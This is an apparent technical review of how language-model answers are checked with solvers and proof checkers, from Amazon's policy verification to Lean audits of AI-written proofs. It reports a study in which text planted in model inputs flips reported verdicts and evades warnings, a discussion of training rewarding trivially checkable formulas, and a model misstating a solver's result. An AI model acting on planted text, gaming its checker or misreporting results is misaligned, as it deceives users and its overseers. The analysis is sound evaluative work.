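A case study of the airline Ryanair's refund policy shows the kinds of problems reviewers find. The policy begins by ruling out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and much later lists exceptions, such as for passengers who were denied boarding. The model turned the general rule and the exception into two rules that contradict each other. Catala avoids this by letting exceptions override the general rule. Another sentence in the policy offers a possible refund after a five-hour delay but doesn't make clear whether passengers who flew anyway can claim it, so somebody has to decide how to interpret it.

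The review took several person-hours. After the review, the system certified 20 of the 44 valid answers, up from 11, and none of the 18 faulty ones, down from 2. But only about a third of these test items were new to the reviewers, and 18 faulty answers are too few to establish that the error rate is low.

### Three translations and seven verdicts

After the chatbot drafts an answer to a customer's question, three language models independently translate the question and answer into premises and a claim. If the customer asks, "I'm full-time and I've been here for 18 months. Can I take parental leave?" and the drafted answer is "Yes", the premises are that the person is full-time and has 18 months of service, and the claim is that they are eligible for parental leave.

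The solver then compares the translations. The confidence in a premise-claim pair is the share of the three translations that entail "if the premises hold, so does the claim" without making the premises contradictory. By default, the system that An and colleagues tested accepts a pair only if all three do. Write M for the policy model, P for the premises and C for the claim. The possible verdicts are:

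| Verdict | When the system returns it |
|---|---|
| Valid | M and P entail C |
| Invalid | M and P entail ¬C |
| Satisfiable | M and P entail neither |
| Impossible | P contradicts M |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few translations agree |
| No translations | The text doesn't fit the policy's variables |
| Too complex | The text or its translation exceeds a size limit |

This system often gives a more specific result where Jülich's systems would return "Undetermined". For "Satisfiable", it returns one scenario where the claim is true and one where it is false. For an ambiguous translation, it returns two of the competing readings and a case where they differ. "Too complex" can result from the limits on deciding arithmetic. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that non-linear arithmetic may cause this verdict or a timeout.

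An and colleagues illustrate Satisfiable with a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off and pay a $10 processing fee. They can pay up to half the fee in credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value, but this reduces their discount to 25%. Tax adds 10%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers no.

Without credits, she pays

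(50 × 0.75 × 0.60 + 10) × 1.1 = $35.75

which is too much. With $15 of credits, which cost her $9, the fee is 50 × 0.75 × 0.75 + 10 = $38.125. She owes $23.125 of that in cash, so she pays

(9 + 23.125) × 1.1 = $35.34

and can get in. The solver found both scenarios and returned Satisfiable, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, asked directly, both judged the chatbot's "no" to be correct. The verdict still depends on the translation. If "Can I visit?" means "Is there a way for me to get in?", then "no" is simply wrong, and the verdict should have been Invalid.

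The form of a rule can matter just as much. AWS recommends writing rules as "if … then", and its example is

(isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12) → eligibleForParentalLeave

Suppose a full-time employee with 6 months of service asks about leave and the chatbot correctly says no. If the policy model contains only this rule, the verdict is Satisfiable, because the rule has no consequences for people who don't meet its condition. A repair in AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* has the same effect. The original policy has one rule that gives leave to all full-time employees and another that denies it to anyone with 6 months or less. To remove the conflict, AWS suggests merging them into a single rule that gives leave to full-time employees with more than 6 months. The merged rule doesn't deny leave to anyone, so the system would stop marking a wrong "yes" to a new employee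 as Invalid.

A Valid verdict also covers only what the policy's variables can express. In an example from AWS, the statement "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" may be judged Valid if no variable records whether a note is fake. The system should list the fake note among the parts it couldn't translate, but the service only reports findings and doesn't block answers, so the developer has to act on them.

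Nihill, in *AWS’s Automated Reasoning Group has a way to fight AI hallucinations*, reports that Byron Cook, who leads that group and co-wrote the Amazon paper, said the method might not work as well in ambiguous cases, such as whether an experimental idea in physics is "true". Cook also gave an example of a puzzle that automated reasoning couldn't answer, the barber who shaves all the men in town who don't shave themselves. As worded, the puzzle has an answer if the barber is a man in town. He shaves himself, because otherwise he would be one of the men he shaves. The paradox needs a barber who shaves all *and only* those men, and a solver can show that no such barber exists. Amazon's scheme would probably label this Impossible. Ambiguity is the more serious limit, because a model must choose one reading of the text before the solver receives a formula.

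### What "99% soundness" measures

An and colleagues report that the system "exceeds 99% soundness". This is a measured rate, and its denominator is every answer checked, including those the system didn't certify:

soundness = 1 − (faulty answers certified as Valid ÷ all answers checked)

Answers that the system declines to certify count in its favour, so a system that never returns Valid scores 100%. One that returned Valid for 16 out of 1,689 answers, and was wrong every time, would score 99.1%. The researchers acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, and they also report *recall*, the share of valid answers that the system certifies. They chose the measure because companies with thousands of conversations a day want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval.

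The test used unreviewed policy models and a version of ConditionalQA, a collection of questions about policy documents, with answers that hold only under stated conditions. Of the 563 answers in this version, 377 are valid. Most of the 186 faulty ones were made by editing valid answers, for example by removing a condition or reversing the conclusion. The system judged each answer three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

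| Method | Valid answers certified (of 1,131) | Faulty answers certified (of 558) | Amazon's "soundness" | Faulty share of certified answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| Amazon, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 7.3% |

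The system failed to certify 962 of the 1,131 valid answers, or 85.1%. About one in 18 of the answers it certified was faulty. Because each item ran three times, the ten faulty approvals may come from as few as four items, so all these error rates are rough. LINC has the highest "soundness" partly because it failed to produce any verdict in 696 cases.

Requiring three translations to agree removed 17 faulty approvals and 148 correct ones, but ten faulty approvals remained. Independent errors would rarely pass this test, so those ten probably come from mistakes the translators share or from the policy model, which all three use.

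Claude Sonnet 4.5, which read the document and judged each answer directly, certified more than three times as many valid answers as Amazon's system, and only a slightly larger share of its approvals were wrong. Both made so few errors that this difference in error rates could easily be due to chance. This test therefore gives little reason to think that an answer certified by Amazon's system is much more likely to be right than one approved by a good model. Amazon's system does supply the rules and values behind each verdict, which someone else can recheck, and a judge model provides nothing equivalent.

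Amazon's reply to the low recall is that the chatbot can revise a rejected answer using the solver's feedback, for instance by telling the senior to buy credits. With reviewed policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers with a Valid verdict from 9% to 46%. The system issued those verdicts itself, and each round gives a faulty answer another chance to pass. In a separate experiment on ConditionalQA with up to ten rounds, soundness was 89.9% as judged by a panel of three ordinary model calls. That panel rejects about two thirds of valid answers, so the true figure may be considerably higher. Of the 14 questions that can't be answered from the documents, only 1 ended up with a Valid verdict, compared with 9 to 14 under the other methods.

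### A worked example

The test doesn't show how many wrong answers a company's customers would see, because that also depends on how often its chatbot is right. Suppose the chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 9,000 are valid and 1,000 are faulty. *This mix is an assumption.* The rates come from the test with three translations, where the system certified 169 of 1,131 valid answers (14.9%) and 10 of 558 faulty ones (1.8%):

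- Valid answers certified: 9,000 × 169/1,131 ≈ 1,345
- Valid answers held back: 9,000 − 1,345 = 7,655
- Faulty answers certified: 1,000 × 10/558 ≈ 18
- Faulty answers held back: 1,000 − 18 = 982

If the company sends out only certified answers, customers receive 1,363 of them, and 18 (1.3%) are faulty. Without the check, 10% would have been. The cost is that the company holds back 8,637 answers, most of them valid. Of those, 982 are faulty, or 11.4%. An employee who learns only that the system didn't certify an answer has therefore learned almost nothing, since 10% of all answers were faulty to begin with. (A specific verdict such as Invalid may be more informative, but An and colleagues didn't report error rates for each verdict.)

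The results change a lot with the assumed mix:

| Assumed share of valid answers | Valid answers held back | Faulty answers certified | Faulty share of certified answers | Amazon's "soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8,421 | 2 | 0.1% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 7,655 | 18 | 1.3% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 4,253 | 90 | 10.7% | 99.1% |

In the last row, more than one in ten certified answers is faulty, even though the system has "99% soundness". A company considering the service should ask what share of certified answers is faulty, measured on its own chatbot's mistakes. The researchers caution that their edited answers may not resemble real models' errors.

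### Letting a model decide what is true

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, use the language model as a source of facts instead of a translator. In logic, each basic statement, such as "propranolol is safe in asthma", has a truth value, and fixed rules determine the value of longer statements built from it. A person or a database usually supplies the basic values, but here the model supplies them by answering separately whether it can verify each basic statement and whether it can refute it.

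A model can verify a statement, refute it, do both or do neither. For "America was discovered in 1492", the model could do neither, because the statement is acceptable as European history but ignores everyone who arrived earlier. The larger models in the tests both verified and refuted about 30% of the statements. In standard logic, one such contradiction would entail every statement, so Allen and colleagues use a *paraconsistent* logic, in which a contradiction about one drug doesn't allow the system to derive arbitrary claims about another.

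They prove that the system is sound and complete. Soundness here means that if it derives a conclusion from some premises, the conclusion holds under every assignment of truth values that makes the premises hold. The proof is short:

1. The system stores each of the model's answers, so no value changes during a derivation.
2. The stored answers form a table that gives each basic statement a value.
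3. Such a table is an ordinary assignment of truth values, and an earlier theorem by Thomas Ferguson, one of the paper's authors, already covers all of those.

The proof of completeness uses the reverse step: any ordinary assignment can be written as a table of stored answers.

The proof doesn't depend on the answers being right, and would hold even if the system filled in the table at random. If the model wrongly verifies that propranolol is safe in asthma, and a premise allows patients with asthma to take any drug that is safe in asthma, the system correctly derives that these patients may take propranolol, which can cause a dangerous asthma attack. The theorem guarantees the derivation, and Allen and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't concern the quality of the values.

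They measured that quality separately, on 400 true-or-false items from each of two question sets. The larger models gave a definite value, either verified or refuted but not both, for about 59% of the items. On those items, they scored 0.70 and 0.74 out of 1 on a measure that averages performance on true and false items. When asked a single true-or-false question about every item, they scored 0.63 and 0.66. Asking twice and abstaining on conflicts therefore helps somewhat, though the first pair of scores excludes the items on which the models abstained. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 and 2025.

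The method may be more useful for finding bad rules. The system inferred 712 more statements from 228 about medicines, and the model's answers contradicted the inferences in 92 places. One inference was that opioids are not addictive. The system recorded the conflict and continued reasoning about other drugs.

### Reporting what the solver found

A language model can report a wrong answer even when the verdict behind it is correct. In the problem about Olympic medals, GPT-5 answered "uncertain" although it had a valid proof. Huang and Deng isolated this reporting step in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (June 2026). They gave five small open-weight models a formula and a solver's independently checked verdict on whether anything could make the formula true. Each model had to restate the verdict and then give the conclusion, so any error was a reporting error.

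With neutral instructions, only Llama 3.1 misreported any conclusions, 4 out of 240. The researchers then added misleading text to the material the models read alongside the verdict, as could happen if a system quotes a web page or a customer's document. With this text, the models gave the opposite conclusion more than half the time. A warning in the prompt to distrust such text reduced the rate to about one in seven, but text written to get around the warning raised the rate again.

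In over half of these failures, the model restated the solver's verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion. A monitor that compares only the restated verdict with the solver's would miss these cases. Huang and Deng's remedy is to have an ordinary program, instead of the model, print the conclusion from the verdict. This works whenever the verdict determines the answer, as in "Sam may take parental leave". A model could still add an explanation, but a customer might believe it over the printed line.

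The study used models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may resist planted text better. Amazon's design also avoids part of the problem because the chatbot writes its answer before the check, so the customer can receive the exact wording the system checked. But if the chatbot promises Sam *paid* leave from Monday and the policy has no variable for pay or dates, the promise goes out unchecked unless the developer looks at the list of untranslated claims.

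### What each system guarantees when everything works

A component can work as specified only if it has a specification. The solver has an exact one. The translator's would have to be "write a formula that means what the text means", which no program can check. If we assume that the translator meets it, and that the solver finishes, the systems guarantee the following:

- **LINC:** the answer is correct given the premises. If they settle the question, it is true or false, and otherwise it is uncertain.
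- **Semantic Self-Verification:** the answer follows from the conditions in the problem. Without the assumption about translation, "verified" guarantees only that each formula agrees with two examples by the same model.
- **Automated Reasoning checks:** the claims that the system translated follow from the policy model and the facts in the conversation. Whether the customer stated those facts truthfully is outside the guarantee, and so are any untranslated claims.
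- **Allen and colleagues' system:** every derived conclusion follows from the premises in their logic, whatever values the model supplies. Whether a basic statement is true depends entirely on the model.
- **Huang and Deng's printed verdict:** the customer reads what the solver decided about the formula. If the formula counts temp months, Sam reads that he may take leave.

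## Experiments in training models to decide or to prove their answers

The systems in those tests put a checking layer around a language model and leave the model unchanged. Some developers want to train the model too. Doolittle's post calls for a new training objective, and Pramaana plans to train the models that translate questions and find proofs. Researchers have trained models to judge entailment on their own and to produce output that a separate program can check.

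### Training a model to give the verdict

Fragments of English suit these experiments because a theorem prover can label as many problems as researchers need. Schlegel and colleagues trained three small language models, RoBERTa, XLNet and Electra, to classify sets of sentences as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. They used 60,000 training problems for each fragment and used different nouns and verbs in the test problems. Madusanka and colleagues later did the same with T5 and DeBERTa, using 120,000 problems per fragment from the narrow band where random problems tend to be hard. About half the problems in both experiments were satisfiable, so guessing would score about 50%.

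| What sentences may contain | Satisfiability | RoBERTa, XLNet and Electra (average) | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogistic forms and terms like "non-artist" | NLOGSPACE-complete | 76% | 88% |
| Syllogistic forms and transitive verbs | NLOGSPACE-complete | 93% | |
| Syllogistic forms and "who is" | PTIME-complete | 94% | |
| Syllogistic forms, "who is" and "who is not" | NP-complete | 80% | 81% |
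| Transitive verbs and terms like "non-artist" | EXPTIME-complete | 74% | 80% |
| Transitive verbs and relative clauses together | EXPTIME-complete | | 75% |
| The same, with restricted pronouns | NEXPTIME-complete | | 70% |

The scores of the three older models have little relation to the complexity classes. T5's accuracy falls as the class gets harder, but the sentences also get longer, which could explain some of the fall. When Madusanka and colleagues trained T5 on all five of their fragments at once, with 120,000 problems from each, its accuracy on the fragment with pronouns rose from 70% to 82%. Training on easy fragments shouldn't help that much with problems that are hard for the reasons the theorems describe. The researchers wondered whether their problems were as difficult as they had intended.

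### Problems unlike the training set

A model that scores well on familiar problems may have learned to follow the logic, or only to spot signs that usually go with a contradiction. Schlegel and colleagues tested this using the arrow diagrams for syllogisms, such as nurse → member → not contractor. They built contradictory sets of sentences around a path of a chosen length, and made satisfiable sets by reversing one arrow in such a path. After training on paths of two to six arrows, RoBERTa scored 96% on problems with paths of up to ten, while the other two models failed to learn the task. On randomly generated problems from the same fragment, RoBERTa scored 54%, barely better than guessing, although its training problems had included every kind of contradiction the fragment allows.

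In another experiment, the researchers trained models on contradictions that took the theorem prover at least 22 lines to prove. In the fragment with "who is", these models recognised 99% of contradictions with proofs of 42 lines or more, but only 33% of those with proofs of 12 lines or fewer. Models that could follow the long proofs would rarely miss the short ones, so these models had apparently learned what sets with long proofs tend to look like.

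T5 also did worse on larger problems. Madusanka and colleagues trained it on problems with up to 16 different nouns and verbs, and its accuracy on syllogisms fell from 88% to 71% when the problems had more than about 20.

All these models are small and several years old. Current models would probably score far higher, and they can write and run a program that follows the arrows. But even a perfect test score wouldn't make a model a decision procedure. If a model answers 8,000 test problems without a mistake, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1 in 2,700, but only on problems generated in the same way. When it does make a mistake, nothing in the answer shows that it is wrong. By contrast, a mathematical proof shows that the arrow-following program is right on every set of syllogistic sentences.

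### Proving each answer to a verifier

An accuracy figure describes a model's answers on average, but a user usually wants to know whether a particular answer is correct. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to give a proof along with its answer. They call this a *Self-Proving model* and base it on *interactive proofs*, which Goldwasser and two colleagues introduced in 1985.

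In an interactive proof, a *prover* tries to convince a *verifier* by answering its questions. The verifier is a simple program with limited computing power, while the prover may be far more powerful and may be dishonest. In a standard example, Paul tells Veronica, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks Paul whether she swapped them. Paul can always tell if the colours differ, but if the balls are identical he has to guess, and his chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

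The general definition starts from a function F that gives the one correct answer F(x) to each input x. A verifier for F has two properties:

- **Completeness:** there is an honest prover that always convinces the verifier of the correct answer, on every input.
- **Soundness:** if the answer is wrong, no prover can convince the verifier with probability greater than s, on any input.

The number s is the soundness error, which for Veronica is 1/2 after one round and 1/2²⁰ after 20 rounds. A person has to prove both properties by analysing the verifier's code, so nobody trains the verifier.

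The promise about the model is weaker. Its *verifiability* is the probability that the verifier accepts its answer when someone draws the input at random from a stated distribution. Suppose this probability is at least β. The verifier accepts only if the answer is correct or if a wrong answer fools it, so

β ≤ P(verifier accepts) ≤ P(answer is correct) + s

and the model is correct with probability at least β − s. This is an average over inputs. If customers send inputs of a different kind, the model may fail to prove its answers much more often. But the verifier's soundness holds for every input and every prover, so it will still reject wrong answers, including those of a badly trained model or a malicious one.

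### Training on greatest common divisors

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on the greatest common divisor (GCD), the largest number that divides two given numbers. Take 212 and 159, whose GCD is 53. To prove this, the model supplies two whole numbers, here 1 and −1, and the verifier checks that

1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53

and that 53 divides both 212 and 159. Any number that divides 212 and 159 must also divide the left side, so it divides 53 and can't be larger. If the model claims 51 instead, the verifier finds that 51 doesn't divide 212. If it claims 1, which does divide both, it can't supply the two numbers, because every such sum is a multiple of 53. The soundness error is therefore zero, and the verifier doesn't need to ask any questions.

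The simplest training method, Transcript Learning, trains the model on examples that each contain an input, its correct answer and a proof that the verifier accepts. An annotated version also includes, before each proof, steps of Euclid's algorithm for finding the greatest common divisor. The researchers trained a tiny model with under 7 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

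| Training examples contain | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers, intermediate steps and proofs | 98.6% | 96.7% |

Models shown only the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm in training also proved answers for pairs of numbers that need more steps, so they hadn't just learned to copy out the procedure. Even with the best training, the verifier rejected 3.3% of answers, and more than half of those were correct. Better training would reduce these rejections but wouldn't make an accepted answer more trustworthy, because its trustworthiness depends only on the verifier.

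Transcript Learning needs accepted proofs to imitate. Amit and colleagues also describe a reinforcement-learning method in which the model generates its own proofs and learns from the ones the verifier accepts. This works only if the model can already produce some accepted proofs, since otherwise it has nothing to learn from. They analysed this method mathematically but didn't test it. They also proved that Transcript Learning reaches high verifiability under certain assumptions, including a convexity condition that neural networks don't generally satisfy.

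Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs exist for every class of questions that a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory. This includes questions outside arithmetic, such as those in the easier English fragments. However, someone has to define F before anyone can write a verifier for it. Algebra textbooks define the GCD, but "May Sam take parental leave?" has no F until somebody decides whether temp months count, and nobody can write down an F that covers whatever a customer might type. A developer could use a second language model as the verifier, but nobody could prove its soundness, so the guarantee about every input would be lost.

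### Letting a model choose only valid steps

*Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) introduces LogicGuide, an early attempt to combine certificates with English. The model first translates the premises of a problem into formulas. Suppose the mouse visits the tiger, whatever visits the tiger also visits the mouse, and whatever visits the mouse is blue. Whenever the model starts a formal inference, a theorem-proving program called Peano lists every conclusion that follows in one step, and the software blocks the model from writing anything else. At first the list includes "the mouse visits the mouse". Once the model chooses that, the list also includes "the mouse is blue". The model then puts each formal step into English.

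Each formal step therefore follows from the formulas, but Poesia and colleagues point out that the software can't guarantee that the formulas match the English. In their experiments, translation errors mostly left the model unable to prove anything and rarely led to a wrong answer. The method raised the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 13B by up to 35% on collections of logic puzzles.

The researchers then used the certified reasoning for training. A common way for a model to improve itself is to solve many problems and train on the solutions that reached the right answer. This works badly on true-or-false questions, because a guess is right about half the time. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40 questions out of 100 and guesses on the other 60. It gets about 70 right, but 30 of those are guesses, so more than 40% of its new training data contains unsound reasoning. LLaMA didn't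 improve when it trained this way, but its accuracy on one set of puzzles rose by up to 17% when it trained only on solutions that Peano had certified.

GPT-3.5 Turbo also improved after training on its own certified solutions, including on questions from real standardised exams that it answered without LogicGuide. The training had apparently made it reason better. But its exam answers had no certificates, so a reader had no more assurance about any one of them than before.

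### Checking a chain of reasoning and listing its premises

Unlike LogicGuide, which restricts what a model can write, VeriCoT (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) lets the model reason freely and checks each step afterwards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translates each step into a formula, and a solver tests whether it follows from what came before. If the step neither follows from nor contradicts what came before, Claude looks for premises in the question, the source document or common knowledge that would make it follow.

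Suppose a rule grants benefits to children under 21 who live with a parent, and a model has to say whether Charlie, born in 2005, qualified in 2023. One step of its reasoning is that Charlie was at most 18. This doesn't follow from his year of birth alone, so VeriCoT adds a premise from common knowledge:

∀x ∀y ( age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x) )

or in words: a person's age in any year is at most that year minus their year of birth. The step now follows, and a reader can see the assumption behind it.

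The paper claims that if the step had been "Charlie is at most 15", VeriCoT would have reported a contradiction with this premise. This is wrong because anyone who is at most 15 is also at most 18. The solver would find the step consistent with the premise but not implied by it. VeriCoT would still reject the step if it found no premise to support it, but for a different reason.

Most of the chains of reasoning that passed VeriCoT's check did so only because it could add premises. On the puzzles in ProofWriter, 45.2% of Claude's chains passed, but only 3.3% did when VeriCoT couldn't add premises. On SARA, a set of questions about US tax law, the figures were 15.2% and 0.6%. A language model acting as judge rated about one in six of the common-knowledge premises for the tax questions as unacceptable. Chains that passed still had the right final answer more often than chains overall, by 94.1%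 to 75.8% on ProofWriter. The difference was smaller on the tax questions (87.0% against 80.0%) and on biomedical ones (84.3% against 81.4%).

Feng and colleagues also used the check to train a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They first trained it to imitate about 1,200 chains of reasoning by Claude, either chosen at random or chosen only from those that passed. They then applied preference training to the version that had imitated passing chains. They used about 900 pairs of attempts at the same problem, one that passed and one that failed, to make the model more likely to produce reasoning like the passing one.

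| Training | Biomedical: passed the check | Biomedical: correct | ProofWriter: passed the check | ProofWriter: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 77.4% | 21.8% | 47.5% |
| Random chains | 22.9% | 78.5% | 24.6% | 47.3% |
| Passing chains only | 22.9% | 79.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |
| Passing chains, then preferences | 26.8% | 79.4% | 27.8% | 51.8% |

Using the check to choose examples improved accuracy somewhat, without anyone needing to know the right answers. Preference training mainly raised the pass rate and did little for accuracy. Nearly three quarters of the trained model's chains still failed the check. Feng and colleagues state that a pass shows only that the formulas follow from the premises, and that the formulas or the premises may be wrong.

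### Checks in the middle of reasoning

In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model to call the checker while it reasons. The model writes some reasoning in English, then a short program that tests or calculates something, often with the solver Z3. A separate computer runs the program and returns the output, and the model continues from there.

To make training examples, the researchers took correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 split them into steps, write a program for each and predict its output. They kept a step if the prediction was right. If it was slightly off, a model rewrote the English to agree with the output. This check catches programs that don't do what Claude expected, but not programs that test something other than what the English step claims. The researchers trained their model on about 14,000 examples,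 then used reinforcement learning on about 3,500 harder problems.

The abstract reports that the models beat the previous best by 10.4% and 14.2%, but these are relative gains over the best models that reason only in English. In percentage points, the average over six collections of logic, maths and science problems rose from 47.0% to 51.9% for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 51.3% to 58.6% for one with 14 billion. SimpleTIR, a 7-billion-parameter model that runs Python mainly to calculate, averaged 49.4%. It also did about twice as well on competition maths (41.0% against 20.8%). On questions about US tax law, the new model scored 64.7%, compared with 61.0% for the best of the six other models tested.

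Cao and colleagues also trained a model on the same problems without any programs, and it averaged 37.0%. The large gap between this model and the one trained with programs is hard to interpret. The model trained without programs did worse than the standard Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 43.7%, so the English-only training may have been poor. It also couldn't run code, so the gap includes the benefit of doing calculations in code.

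The paper's conclusion claims "interpretable step-level correctness guarantees", but the training doesn't provide them. The reward depends on the final answer and the format. A well-formed response scores about 4 points if the answer is right and −2 if it is wrong, whatever the solver returned. Nothing forces the model to accept the solver's result either. In one example from an earlier version, the task was to find the smallest positive cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers, which is 27 (8 + 9 + 10). The model proposed 81, which isn't a cube, and its program printed "DISPROVED". The model then wrote that "upon closer inspection" the program had confirmed 81. Huang and Deng's small models often did much the same after reading misleading text, but this model hadn't read any.

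That version made the model check every step. The researchers blamed this requirement for the error, since trying the first few cubes would have been easier than writing a solver program. They now let the model decide when to check, which improved its maths scores but leaves some steps in a finished answer unchecked.

### Whether training rewards easy translations

If a model writes its own formulas and training rewards it whenever the checker accepts one, the easiest way to earn the reward is to write trivially true formulas, such as "12 = 12". Whether this is a risk depends on who writes the formulas and what earns the reward.

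| System | Who writes the formula | What training favours |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Proving models | Nobody, since the task is already formal | Proofs that the verifier accepts |
| LogicGuide | The model in training | Certified solutions |
| VeriCoT | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Reasoning that passes the check |
| Cao and colleagues' model | The model in training | Correct final answers in the right format |

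The GCD model can't cheat this way because the verifier already has the two numbers and the claimed answer. In VeriCoT, Claude translates the smaller model's English into formulas, but the smaller model could still learn to write steps that are easy to prove, such as ones that repeat the question.

The results for VeriCoT give some indirect evidence. After preference training, wrong answers passed the check on 4.5% of all biomedical questions, up from 3.3%, and on 4.8% of all ProofWriter questions, up from 4.3%. Feng and colleagues also tried short runs of reinforcement learning, of only four steps. Adding the check to a reward for correct answers raised the pass rate by about two percentage points on both sets of questions, but the reasoning chains that passed were about two points less likely to be correct.

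A similar thing happened without training when Claude could see why its reasoning had failed and revise it. On ProofWriter, the pass rate rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, but wrong answers that passed also rose, from 2.7% to 6.0% of all questions. Claude's overall accuracy fell slightly. On biomedical questions, chains that passed after revision were a little more likely to be correct than those that passed before it.

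These figures are consistent with the worry that models learn to satisfy the checker, but they don't establish it. When more answers pass, some of the additional ones will be on harder questions, where mistakes are more common. The differences are also small, and they concern final answers, while the worry is about translations.

Cao and colleagues measured something closer to the translations but misread the result. They report that the share of steps "formally proven correct" rose from 14.7% to 17.0% during reinforcement learning. In fact, they counted how often the solver returned "satisfiable", which shows only that the formulas are consistent. A solver proves a step by showing that the premises and the step's *negation* are unsatisfiable together, as in the paper's example about demand curves, so a count of satisfiable results would leave that proof out.

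In its opening figure, the paper reports that a formal check disproved 39.3% of the steps in reasoning that reached the right answer. Some of those steps were presumably wrong, but a correct step would also fail if it was badly translated, and the researchers didn't separate the two cases.

Cornish and colleagues come closest to direct evidence. They found that specialised translators often turned false steps into provable formulas, but they tested the models only after training. A cleaner test would give one translator the same false steps before and after training against a checker, and count how many of the resulting formulas the prover accepts each time.

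## Failures and audits of proof checkers in use

A model trained to satisfy a checker could learn to write trivial formulas or to exploit a mistake in the checker itself. Exploiting a mistake would undermine the derivation, which is otherwise the best protected of the four steps. Most of the evidence about how well the safeguards work comes from mathematics, where people use proof assistants most. In 2026 AI systems began producing mathematical proofs far too long for anyone to read, so mathematicians now depend on checkers more than before.

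### What AI systems have proved, and who has checked it

Programs have checked some famous theorems down to the basic rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres and Fermat's Last Theorem among them. Formalising a proof sometimes exposes mistakes that human readers missed. Engineers at the start-up Axiom Math (2026) were formalising a published proof of a result about finite groups when they found counterexamples to an assertion the proof relied on. The theorem still holds, because it has other proofs.

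In November 2026 Axiom announced that it had completed a much larger project, the formal verification of the Stacks Project, a reference work centred on algebraic geometry that mathematicians have been writing since 2005. According to Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, the company's AI agents turned roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. The article doesn't mention any check by people outside Axiom. Such a check would have to compare the Lean definitions with those in the book, which is harder than rerunning the code. A kernel will accept a valid theorem about a wrongly defined object, and because each chapter builds on earlier ones, a wrong definition could affect many later theorems.

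Outsiders have examined some of Axiom's smaller results. The company told Axios that five leading journals had accepted proofs by its system, which people had written up as articles (*AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026).

OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code, according to Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Three papers without Lean code contained a sign error and were retracted, which probably explains why Mehta gives the total as 719. Buzzard recommends several tests before trusting AI-generated Lean code, but he wrote in mid-November that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's papers.

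One test is whether the code proves what the paper claims. In a passage quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), Buzzard counts 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code. For around 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result. He adds that OpenAI never claimed the code covered the main theorems.

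On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, and described this as part of a Millennium Prize problem. (Yang–Mills theories are the mathematical basis of particle physics.) A group of physicists later released the Lean code. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem does not accept unless further properties are also proved. Woit is openly hostile to what he calls OpenAI's hype campaign, but anyone who knows enough physics can test his objection by comparing the Lean theorem with the official description.

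### How outsiders checked the Riemann proof

The most thorough outside check so far concerns a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that there was no paper to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

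A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof. They used four questions that Buzzard had posted the week before:

1. **Is the formal statement right?** It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it there.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
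3. **Does the code prove that statement?** Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. The export is an inert file, so malicious code hidden in the original couldn't interfere with the checking.

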